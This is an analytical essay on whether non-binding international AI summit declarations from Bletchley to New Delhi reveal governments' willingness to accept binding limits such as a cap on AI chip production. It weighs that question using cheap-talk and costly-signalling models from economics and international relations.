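# Non-binding AI summit declarations: cheap talk or costly signals of commitment?

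## What the AI summits produced and what a signature might show

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint declaration setting out shared concerns and principles and promising cooperation. The declarations are non-binding, so a government that endorses one takes on no obligation under international law. States issue such texts on almost every subject and value them because they are flexible and informal. A treaty sometimes follows, but often does not.

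Outside observers cannot directly see how willing a government is to accept real limits on its AI industry. Its public endorsement of a declaration might be evidence of that willingness, but the strength of the evidence depends first on the declaration's content.

### The four summits

The British government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union; New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments acknowledge that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolve only to cooperate more closely, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies at home, while recognising that national approaches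 may differ. The published list is headed as countries represented and has no signature block, so "signature" here loosely means a government's public endorsement.

The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024 and produced two sets of government texts, so counts of its signatories vary. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, along with a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The next day, 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China is on neither list. Sixteen AI companies also made safety commitments in Seoul, but these do not bind any state.

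The Paris summit of February 2025 had a broader agenda, which covered development, jobs and energy as well as safety, and a longer list of signatories. The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries plus the two unions. Late additions probably explain the differences. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

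The fourth summit met in New Delhi in February 2026, and counts of the declaration's endorsers differ because some joined late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations at the close. Three more had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. This time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the text, as did China, Russia and Iran.

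| Text | Date | Endorsers | US | China | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
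| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies at first; later counts are higher | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

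The lists of endorsers have grown while the declarations have focused less on the dangers of AI. The Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi Declaration does not. Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the rest concerns wider access to AI. A longer list is therefore weak evidence of growing support for limits, since the later endorsers agreed to a different text.

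### What makes a text non-binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The last element distinguishes treaties from other documents that governments sign together. The drafters included it because they knew that governments also reach agreements without meaning to make law, as Forteau (2025) recounts in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law.

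Courts distinguish treaties from non-binding statements by looking for an intention to be legally bound. The fullest statement of the test is in the International Court of Justice's 2018 judgment in Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific. The Court held that the terms, the subject-matter and the conditions of the negotiations must demonstrate this intention, and that where the text does not expressly state it, judges may establish it from an objective examination of all the evidence. Because the examination is objective, a government cannot turn a treaty into a non-binding statement by explaining later that it never meant to sign a treaty. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement and found it unnecessary to consider what the two foreign ministers might have intended.

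A document's title also doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. In 2002 the Court held that the Maroua Declaration, which traced a boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria, was a treaty. The UN's treaty office notes that states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only declaring aspirations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, but that each case has to be checked. Forteau points out that an agreement is a treaty if it creates even one international obligation, however many aspirations it also contains.

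The Commission's drafting committee settled on a newer definition in May 2026, which Fife (2026) presented in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*. It defines a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. A statement in the text that the participants do not mean to be bound is "normally sufficient" to identify their intention, although other provisions could contradict it. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For instance, lawyers may use a non-binding text as evidence of how states interpret their existing treaties.

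By these tests the summit declarations are clearly non-binding. The Bletchley text has no clause disclaiming legal force, but its verbs are "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", its promise to act on frontier risks is qualified by "as appropriate", and it contains no quantity, no deadline for any measure and no procedure for disputes. In New Delhi the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a series of initiatives, nearly all of them labelled "voluntary" and several "voluntary and non-binding". The repetition suggests that negotiators wanted to leave no doubt about this. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written shortly before the India summit, described the efforts up to then as limited and principles-based, and called a global AI treaty "a distant dream".

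### A cap on AI chips, for comparison

A binding industrial limit is a legal ceiling on what firms may produce, sell or operate. A cap on the output of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models, is a good example because chips are physical objects that factories can count, and few factories can make the best ones.

Suppose a group of states agreed by treaty to cap their combined annual production of AI chips. They would first have to define which chips count, presumably by a performance threshold, so that the cap would not cover the processors in phones and cars. They would then divide the total into national quotas. The treaty would bind only the states, so each would need a domestic law or licensing scheme to keep its chipmakers within its quota, with inspectors who could see production records and penalties for overruns. Each government would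 be asking its firms to forgo sales, and anyone with the production figures could check whether that government had kept its word.

None of the summit declarations contains anything of the kind or mentions limits on chip production. If anything, the New Delhi text supports the opposite. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", its endorsers recognise the importance of making those resources cheaper and easier to obtain, which would be hard to do for 90 countries with fewer chips.

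A cap would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI processors, including those that the American company Nvidia designs, and still does so mainly in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and coating equipment.

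A cap would miss most current production if Taiwan stayed out, and ASML could keep equipping new factories in countries that had never joined if the Netherlands did. The same concentration would give these four governments unusual power if they acted together, because a chipmaker elsewhere would struggle to replace what they withheld. It is uncertain how long that power would last. TSMC is building in Japan, Germany and Arizona, where it has pledged $165 billion, and Taiwan Insight's *Between the Two Summits* (2026) argues that the concentration that has made Taiwan important is gradually dispersing. As production spreads, a cap would need the consent of more governments.

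Japan and South Korea have endorsed all five summit texts, and the Netherlands has endorsed all but the smaller Seoul one. Taiwan is on none of the lists. It is not a member of the United Nations and most states do not recognise it, so a process built on declarations by states has no obvious place for it. The lists therefore provide no evidence of whether the government with the most direct control over AI chip production is willing to commit. The obstacle is partly the format, since Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory and a chip agreement could in principle include it on a similar basis.

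Taiwan does take part in a different group, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chain for AI and chips. Its inaugural summit brought together Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others (Taipei Times, 2025). By June 2026, Taiwan was taking part as a "non-signatory participant", while the Netherlands, which had attended the first meeting without being a signatory, had just signed the group's declaration (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The group aims to make supply more secure, which is different from agreeing to restrict it. Still, the chip states can evidently meet and coordinate when they think it worthwhile, and they distinguish between attending and signing.

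### Sender, receiver, signal and type

Economists and scholars of international relations study situations in which one side, the *sender*, knows something about itself that the other side, the *receiver*, would like to know. This hidden characteristic is the sender's *type*. The sender does or says something visible, the *signal*, and the receiver uses it to revise its opinion of the type.

Here the sender is a government, and the signal is its endorsement of a declaration. The receivers are those who act on the endorsement, such as another government deciding whether to offer a concession, a chip company deciding whether to build a factory, or a campaign group choosing where to spend its effort. In this simplified version, a government is one of two types. A *willing* government would accept a binding cap on chip output if the other main producers did too, while an *unwilling* one would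 refuse even then. Real governments fall somewhere in between and change after elections, but two types are enough to show how the inference works.

How much an observer can learn from a signature depends on how much more often willing governments sign than unwilling ones. In an invented example, an observer initially thinks that 20 of 100 governments are willing. If all 100 sign, the chance that any given signatory is willing stays at 20%. If all the willing governments sign but only half of the unwilling ones do, 20 of the 60 signatories are willing, and the chance rises to about 33%. If the text deters all but 4 of the 80 unwilling governments, 20 of the 24 signatories are willing, and the chance is about 83%.

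The New Delhi list looks much like the case in which everybody signs. The United States is the clearest example. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that it endorsed the declaration at the same summit where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in a speech that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. That endorsement is very hard to read as a sign of readiness for an international limit on chips.

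The other lists of signatories are less uniform. The United States did not sign in Paris, and China did not sign in Seoul. These absences could be informative, but they could also reflect the host, the wording of the declaration or, in the American case, the change of administration in January 2025, and these need not have anything to do with chips. What, then, should an observer infer from a government's signature on one of these declarations about its willingness to accept a binding cap on AI chip output?

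## Cheap talk: when costless words carry information

A government gives up almost nothing by signing a summit declaration. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as messages that are costless, non-binding and non-verifiable. "Costless" means that sending the message does not in itself change what the sender gains or loses, although the listener's reaction may change it a great deal. "Non-verifiable" means that the listener cannot check the message.

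The declarations nearly fit this definition. Diplomats spend weeks on the wording and ministers have to travel, but this takes about as much effort for a willing government as for an unwilling one, so an observer learns nothing from it.

Cheap talk is different from lying because it may be perfectly honest, like most of what people tell each other about where they will be at eight o'clock. It is also different from vagueness, since a treaty can be vague and still bind, and a precise statement can be cheap talk. "We will make no more than 400,000 AI chips next year" is cheap talk if the government has no obligation to keep to it and lets nobody check. If the government opened its factories' production records to inspectors, it would no longer be engaging in cheap talk. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), distinguishes the two cases by the messages available to the sender.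 In cheap talk, the sender can send any message whatever the truth is, while genuine records limit what it can show.

### Why a listener might believe costless words

Farrell and Rabin begin with a company placing a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows her ability, but the company does not. If she is able, the undemanding job will bore her, and if she is not, the demanding one will exhaust her. She tells the company whether she is able, and it believes her because a bad match would hurt them both.

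Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and the company cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. Sally's claim is self-signalling if she wants the job that suits her, but not if she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability.

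Even when a speaker would benefit from being honest, listeners may ignore everything she says. She then has no reason to make her words depend on what she knows, and if they don't, the listeners are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and an interest in being understood. They argue that in practice people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

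A government that is unwilling to limit its AI industry might still want others to think it is willing. It might gain influence over later negotiations, or its rivals might hold back because they expect it to do the same. To that extent, its signature resembles Sally's claim when she wants the better-paid job. But governments also speak to their own chip companies and investors, who would be alarmed by the prospect of a cap, so an unwilling government may prefer to make its refusal plain. The American speech in New Delhi that rejected global governance of AI was probably such a refusal. The speech was cheap talk, as was the American endorsement of the declaration at the same summit, but it was more informative because a government ready for international limits would have had little reason to give it.

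### How much gets through when interests partly conflict

Governments' interests in limiting AI partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a sender can credibly communicate in such cases. A chip quota illustrates its abstract model well.

Suppose a group of states is setting a chip production quota for one member. Only that member's government knows how many chips the country needs, a number *t* between 0 and 1, and the other states consider every value equally likely. The government sends a message, and the group then chooses a quota *y*. The group wants the quota to match the need, so its loss is (y − t)². The government wants a somewhat larger quota, t + b, so its loss is (y − t − b)². Both sides know *b*, the gap between their preferences.

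Fully honest reporting cannot last, because if the group believed every figure it received, the government would report t + b and get exactly the quota it wanted. The group would then stop believing the figures.

A cruder message can survive. Let the government say only "low" or "high", with a dividing point at *c*. On hearing "low", the group knows that the need lies somewhere between 0 and c, and it sets the quota in the middle, at c/2. On hearing "high", it sets the quota at (1 + c)/2. A government whose need is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise governments just above or below that point would switch. It is indifferent when its preferred quota, c + b, lies halfway between the two quotas on offer:

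c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3 and the quotas are 0.15 and 0.65. A government with a need of 0.25 would like a quota of 0.35. Saying "high" would get it 0.65, which is 0.30 too much, while saying "low" gets it 0.15, which is 0.20 too little, so it tells the truth. The coarse message works because the only exaggeration available is too large to benefit the government. In an autumn 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a student asks whether the sender is lying part of the time. The lecturer says no, because "high" means only that the need is above the dividing point, and the listener understands it that way.

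With more messages, the same condition has to hold at every dividing point. Wolitzky's slides give the resulting equation, which implies that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length *d*, then N intervals have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since d has to be greater than zero, an equilibrium with N distinct messages exists only if

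2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Gap in preferences, b | Most messages possible | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | none |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |

At b = 0.1, two messages are the limit, because a third would require 12b, which is 1.2, to be less than 1. Without communication, the group would set the quota at 0.5 and its average loss would be about 0.083. If the government can say "low" or "high", the average loss falls to about 0.031. The government gains by the same amount, because in this version of the model both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium. Once b reaches 0.25, the government wants a larger quota so strongly that the group can learn nothing from what it says.

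The model has one sender, one listener and one issue. It assumes that the listener knows how far the two parties' interests diverge, which an observer of the AI summits must estimate. But its general result still helps in interpreting declarations. When interests partly conflict, credible cheap talk is imprecise, and it becomes less precise as the conflict grows. Negotiators may therefore write vague texts even when they are acting in good faith.

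They may also have a tactical reason. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the company, it will hire her for that task at an ordinary salary, and if she keeps quiet, it will hire her as a well-paid manager. Her only reason to keep quiet is to protect her bargaining position. Likewise, a government that would accept a cap on chip output might not want to admit it before negotiations over quotas begin. A vague declaration suits such a government as well as it suits one that would never accept a cap.

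### Promises, and two games that governments might be playing

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the government reports a fact about itself. A declaration is also a promise about future conduct, and Farrell and Rabin add a second test for promises. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it.

Whether a promise to limit AI development passes this test depends on what each state would gain by breaking it. The two tables below use Farrell and Rabin's numbers, with the choices relabelled for two states that each decide whether to limit AI development or race ahead. State A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better. The first game is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

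| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B limits, A gets 8 by racing and 7 by limiting. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by limiting. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 6, although they would both get 7 if they both limited. Talking cannot help, because a promise by A to limit is neither self-committing (A would still rather race if B believed it) nor self-signalling (A wants B to limit whatever A itself intends to do).

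The other game is an *assurance game*, often called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here A prefers to limit if B limits, since 9 is more than 8, and to race if B races, since limiting alone would be a disaster. With these numbers, A should limit only if it thinks the chance that B will limit is above seven in eight. Two states that both want mutual limits may therefore both race out of fear. A promise to limit is self-committing in this game, because a state that expects the other to believe its promise and act on it does best by keeping it. Talk can therefore lead both states to limit by raising each one's confidence in the other above the threshold.

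The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that talk should not help even here. A state that secretly plans to race still gets 8 if the other side limits and only 7 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise as an honest state, and the promise conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

Experimenters have since tested Aumann's objection on students playing for small sums, with mixed results. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) let one player in each pair send a written statement of intent before both chose. One version of his game used the assurance payoffs above, multiplied by ten. Pairs reached the best joint outcome 86% of the time with a message and 17% of the time without one. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them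 kept the promise, and pairs cooperated 2% of the time.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Their players announced their intentions simultaneously. Talk raised the share of best joint outcomes only from 5.5% to 18.5% in a game to which Aumann's objection applies. When they changed the payoffs slightly, so that a player who meant to play safe no longer cared what the other did, talk raised the share from 2% to 70%. Charness repeated the first game with one-way messages, and his pairs reached the best outcome 84% of the time. The switch from two-way to one-way messages may explain the difference, although he also used paper rather than computers, and students in Barcelona rather than Manchester.

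The Manchester design is closer to a summit, where governments announce their intentions together. Charness also found that when senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the best outcome became much less common, at 38%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages on his strictest test. Governments often arrive at a summit with their industrial plans already made, and chip factories take years to build, so a declaration may do little to change those plans. The subjects were students playing for about ten dollars, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to that of defence ministries. The experiments do show that a self-serving promise can influence behaviour when both sides would gain by keeping it, and that it has almost no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

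Which game a government is playing depends on what it believes about AI. A government that expects the winner of a race to be safe and dominant faces something like the prisoner's dilemma and is unwilling to limit AI development. One that thinks uncontrolled development would endanger even the winner is willing to limit it, and faces something closer to the assurance game. Two willing governments could reassure each other by talking if each knew the other was willing. But an unwilling government does best when the other side limits development and it does not, so it would gain by posing as willing. A government's announcement that it is willing is therefore among the least reliable kinds of cheap talk.

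Farrell and Rabin give the example of two competing firms that have each been producing as much as suits them. One says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm then holds back until the other cheats, after which both return to full production, the arrangement can sustain itself as long as they care enough about future profits. The proposal is therefore self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because even a firm that plans to cheat would like its rival to cut production for a while. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think that experimental evidence and common sense support the law. Chip-producing states could openly make the kind of agreement that the law forbids between firms, but only if each could see how much the others were producing.

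### A reputation for honesty

The discussion so far has treated each exchange in isolation, but governments deal with one another for decades. In *The Might of the Pen*, the political scientist Anne Sartori (2002) used this fact to develop the main argument for why diplomatic talk can be credible even between adversaries.

Her subject is threats in international disputes. A state that cares little about an issue is tempted to bluff by threatening to fight when it won't. If its opponent calls the bluff and the state backs down, other governments will be less inclined to believe what it says next time. It might then have to fight over an issue that really matters to it, in a dispute that a credible threat could once have settled. So a state often does better to concede on minor issues and save its threats for important ones, and its opponents take those threats seriously because they understand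 this. The threats are still costless, and the incentive to be honest comes from the value of being believed later. Unlike theories of audience costs, this mechanism does not rely on voters to punish a leader who backs down.

Sartori's mechanism works only if others can catch a bluff. It is fairly easy to catch a state bluffing about defending a border, since it either fights or doesn't. Bluffing is much harder to catch when the promise is to develop AI policies "as appropriate", because almost any conduct is consistent with it. A government that signed at Bletchley and then did nothing about AI safety could say that it had found nothing appropriate to do. The mechanism therefore gives little reason to believe the summit declarations. It would give more reason to believe a government that announced on its own behalf that it would accept a cap of a specific size if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan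 and the Netherlands did too. The announcement would still be cheap talk, but everyone would know if the four agreed and the government then refused.

The penalty also has to matter to the government that would suffer it. A minister who expects to leave office within two years may not care much whether foreigners believe the next minister. Scholars disagree about how far a reputation earned in one kind of dispute carries over to another. A government known for honouring its military threats may still break its word about industrial policy, where its companies stand to lose money.

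### What a consensus text can convey

Summit declarations add a difficulty that none of these models has, because the sender doesn't write its own message. A host that wants many endorsers has to find wording that the most reluctant guests can accept, so governments as opposed as the United States and China endorse the same text. Game theorists call this *pooling*, meaning that willing and unwilling senders send the same signal.

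In the earlier example, all 100 governments signed the text, so their signatures could not show which of them were willing. This holds even if governments sign only what they sincerely accept, because a government that would refuse any cap on chip output can still honestly endorse a weak text about cooperation.

Hosts cannot solve the problem just by writing stronger declarations. If the text remains non-binding and nobody can check compliance, unwilling governments will still sign whenever the benefit of looking cooperative outweighs the embarrassment of being found out. A declaration would deter them only if signing it hurt them more than it hurt willing governments.

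A consensus text can still carry some information, mainly on matters where the signatories' interests coincide. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. A government that planned to dismiss the danger in later negotiations had some reason to avoid acknowledging it. The acknowledgement is modest evidence of what governments believed in 2023, but weaker evidence that they were ready to limit anything, since a government may think a technology is dangerous and still want to have it first.

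What a text emphasizes may also carry information. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy one and does not care which. Praising both would carry no information, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds in the example. Similarly, a government that always wants to seem cooperative could credibly say which of two measures it minds less, such as reporting rules rather than production limits. This works only if it has no strong preference about which one the others choose, and Wolitzky notes that such results may not survive even small preferences of that kind. It is also hard to know whose ranking a joint declaration reflects. The shift in emphasis from catastrophic harm at Bletchley to access to AI in New Delhi may have reflected the hosts' priorities more than those of the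 governments that signed both texts.

The negotiations may be more informative than the document they produce. Trager (2024) points out in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that, as the game theorists Aumann and Hart showed, some information emerges only through discussion, when one side reveals something after the other has done so. A published declaration leaves out that exchange, so outsiders see only that everyone signed. The diplomats in the room may also know which government insisted on the word "voluntary" and what it offered in return.

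Asking a different question could also make a costless answer more informative. Lecture notes from Columbia University describe a hunt that succeeds only if everybody takes part. Each hunter privately knows the cost of joining, and they hold a costless vote before setting out. Those who find the cost too high gain nothing by falsely voting yes, so the vote can reveal who is willing. The equivalent for AI chips would be to ask each main producing country whether it would accept a cap if all the others did. The comparison is imperfect, because a hunter who stays at home gains nothing from the others' efforts, whereas a country that kept making chips without a cap would win orders from competitors that had cut production. This would give an unwilling government a motive to say yes falsely, which would disappear only if no country had to cut production until all of them had visibly put their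 limits in place. None of the summit declarations contains a conditional pledge of this kind.

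## Costly signals: what makes a commitment believable

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act can deter pretenders, using hiring as his example. An employer wants able workers but cannot identify them, so it pays more to applicants with a certain amount of schooling. Suppose the schooling teaches nothing useful. An able worker produces 2 and a less able one produces 1, and the employer pays 2 to applicants with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for a less able applicant, but only 0.5 for an able one.

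If the employer asks for 1.5 units, an able applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 available without studying. A less able applicant would end up with only 0.5, and so doesn't study. The employer is therefore right to expect schooled applicants to be able. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect, while below 1 everybody studies and above 2 nobody does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises the condition behind this result, which is that schooling must cost the less able so much more that they have no incentive to pretend.

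The same reasoning applies to governments. An act *separates* willing governments from unwilling ones if

cost to a willing government < benefit of winning others' trust < cost to an unwilling government.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a government, perhaps because other states then offer it concessions in a negotiation over chips. If an act costs 4 for a government willing to keep its commitment and 15 for an unwilling one, only the willing government will do it, since it gains 6 and the unwilling one would lose 5. Signing a summit declaration might cost either government 0.1 in staff time. Both would gain 9.9 if signing earned them trust, so both sign, and observers who understand this learn nothing from either signature.

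Raising the cost of signing would not help if it rose equally for everyone. At a cost of 8, both governments would still sign, and at 12 neither would. No cost in between would lead only one of them to sign. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) traces the logic of signalling to the idea that rational agents act only when they expect a net benefit, so an act is convincing only if a pretender would lose by it. A high cost alone therefore does not make a summit informative.

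An act that costs all governments the same can separate the willing from the unwilling only if they value trust differently. If trust is worth 10 to a willing government and 6 to an unwilling one, only the willing government will take an action that costs 8. But if trust is worth 14 to the unwilling government, it will accept any cost that the willing one would.

Researchers find it hard to show that costs sort people in this way. *Explaining costly religious practices* says they would have to find that observers respond to the signal, that those who send it really have the trait, and that differences in cost or benefit explain why. Several studies support the first point, showing for instance that observers think better of people who make costly donations. Only one of the studies the paper cites for this also found the signal to be accurate. In that study, people who attended synagogue more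 often cooperated more in an economic game. By the same standard, a warm reaction to a government's signature on an AI declaration would show only that observers respond to signatures.

A high price can also put off people with good intentions. In an experiment reported in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, players could pay to join a separate group before a game in which each decided how much to put into a common pool. Those who paid the high price contributed the largest share of their remaining money, but many cooperative players refused to pay it, and the group with the low price earned the most. A demanding test of commitment to a chip cap might likewise exclude some governments that would have kept to the cap.

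### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to foreign policy in 1997 and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state *sinks costs* when it spends money or effort that it cannot recover, whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it later breaks its word. For example, a leader who publicly threatens war may lose nothing if the threat succeeds, but will look weak after backing down.

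*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) builds on Fearon's model. A defender holds something that a challenger wants. The challenger cannot tell whether the defender is resolved and would fight for it, or unresolved and would give it up. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. After accounting for the chance of losing and the cost of fighting, war is worth 0.3 to the resolved defender and −1.02 to the unresolved one, so the unresolved defender would rather concede and get 0. A challenger that is sure the defender will fight has a 40% chance of staying away.

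A successful bluff would therefore give the unresolved defender a 40% chance of gaining 0.8, or 0.32 on average. To deter this bluff, the resolved defender has to sink 0.32. It is willing to do so because keeping the prize without a war is worth 2.7 more to it than fighting, and a 40% chance of that gain is worth 1.08. Both types would have to sink the same amount, but the resolved defender benefits more from convincing the challenger.

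With tied hands, the unresolved defender would incur the penalty only if the challenger attacked, which happens 60% of the time, so the penalty must be larger, about 0.53, to cancel out the gain from bluffing. The resolved defender never incurs it because it fights when attacked. This is why Fearon finds that states do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. But a large enough penalty can push a state into a war it would otherwise have avoided by conceding.

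In both cases, no defender signals and then backs down, because an unresolved defender doesn't signal at all. Bluffing returns when the largest penalty a state can create is too small. The unresolved defender then copies the resolved one's signal some or all of the time and backs down if challenged. Sawada and colleagues find that war also becomes more likely, because challengers who suspect a bluff sometimes attack a defender that means to fight.

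The penalty for breaking a loosely worded, non-binding AI declaration is probably too small to deter a government from signing one it doesn't intend to honor, although the evidence on how much such penalties hurt is disputed.

### Four kinds of cost

In 2021, the political scientist Kai Quek extended Fearon's distinction to four mechanisms, based on when the sender bears the cost of a signal and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions.

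| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| The sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Quek's example of an instalment cost is a nuclear base in a country that a state has promised to defend. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is a continuing expense. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes a later war less damaging. The lives saved offset part of the expense for a government that expects to fight, but not for one that is bluffing.

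A single act often combines these mechanisms. Mobilising troops sinks costs, but it also improves a state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. An observer has to work out which part of the act would deter a state that was only pretending to be committed.

Researchers soon applied these ideas to AI. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, drew on Quek's work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, also from 2023, examined the signals that AI developers send. It notes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through. It also points to "natural" signals, which organisations give off in the course of ordinary business. A government's subsidies for new chip factories are one example. They are meant to attract industry,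 but other states can also infer something from them about the government's willingness to accept a cap on production.

### Threats and reassurances

Much of this theory concerns threats. A state that threatens war wants others to believe it will act, whereas a state that promises to limit its AI industry wants them to believe it will hold back. Scholars call the willingness to carry out a threat *resolve* and the attempt to convince others of one's restraint *reassurance*. An act that demonstrates resolve can undermine reassurance. For example, a state that spends heavily on AI chips shows that it is serious about competing, which is what its rivals fear.

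The payoffs also differ from those in the deterrence example, where the resolved defender had more to gain from being believed, so an equal cost could separate the types. With a promise of restraint, the pretender may gain as much or more. The two games in the previous section illustrate this, if both tables use the same scale. In the assurance game, a willing state gets 7 when both sides race and 9 when both limit AI development, so it would accept a cost of up to 2 to convince the other side to limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unwilling state gets 6 when both race and 8 when it races alone, so it would accept the same cost, and no sunk cost can separate the two types.

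The problem is worse if the unwilling state is also hostile. *Cooperating to show that you care*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, derives how costly a signal must be to deter senders who value the receiver's losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff of a state that limits alone falls from 6 to 5. A rival that values this loss as much as a gain of its own would sacrifice up to 3 to win the other side's trust, more than the willing state would.

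Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about a much more extreme case. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it fails to convince them, an adversary might attack before the United States acquires such a system. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to prevent that attack, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it also hopes to dominate the adversary later. In their model, any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive United States from sending the signal would also deter a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

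Tied hands can make a commitment believable without revealing which states are willing to limit AI development. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a state which promises to limit development faces a penalty if it then races. With a penalty of 0.5, an unwilling state makes the promise and breaks it, because racing gives it 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, more than the 7 it gets by keeping its word. With a penalty of 1.5, racing would give it only 6.5, so it makes the promise and keeps it. It still prefers this to refusing, which would leave both sides racing and give it 6. Patell and Guest show more generally that willing and unwilling states can both make the promise and keep it when the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

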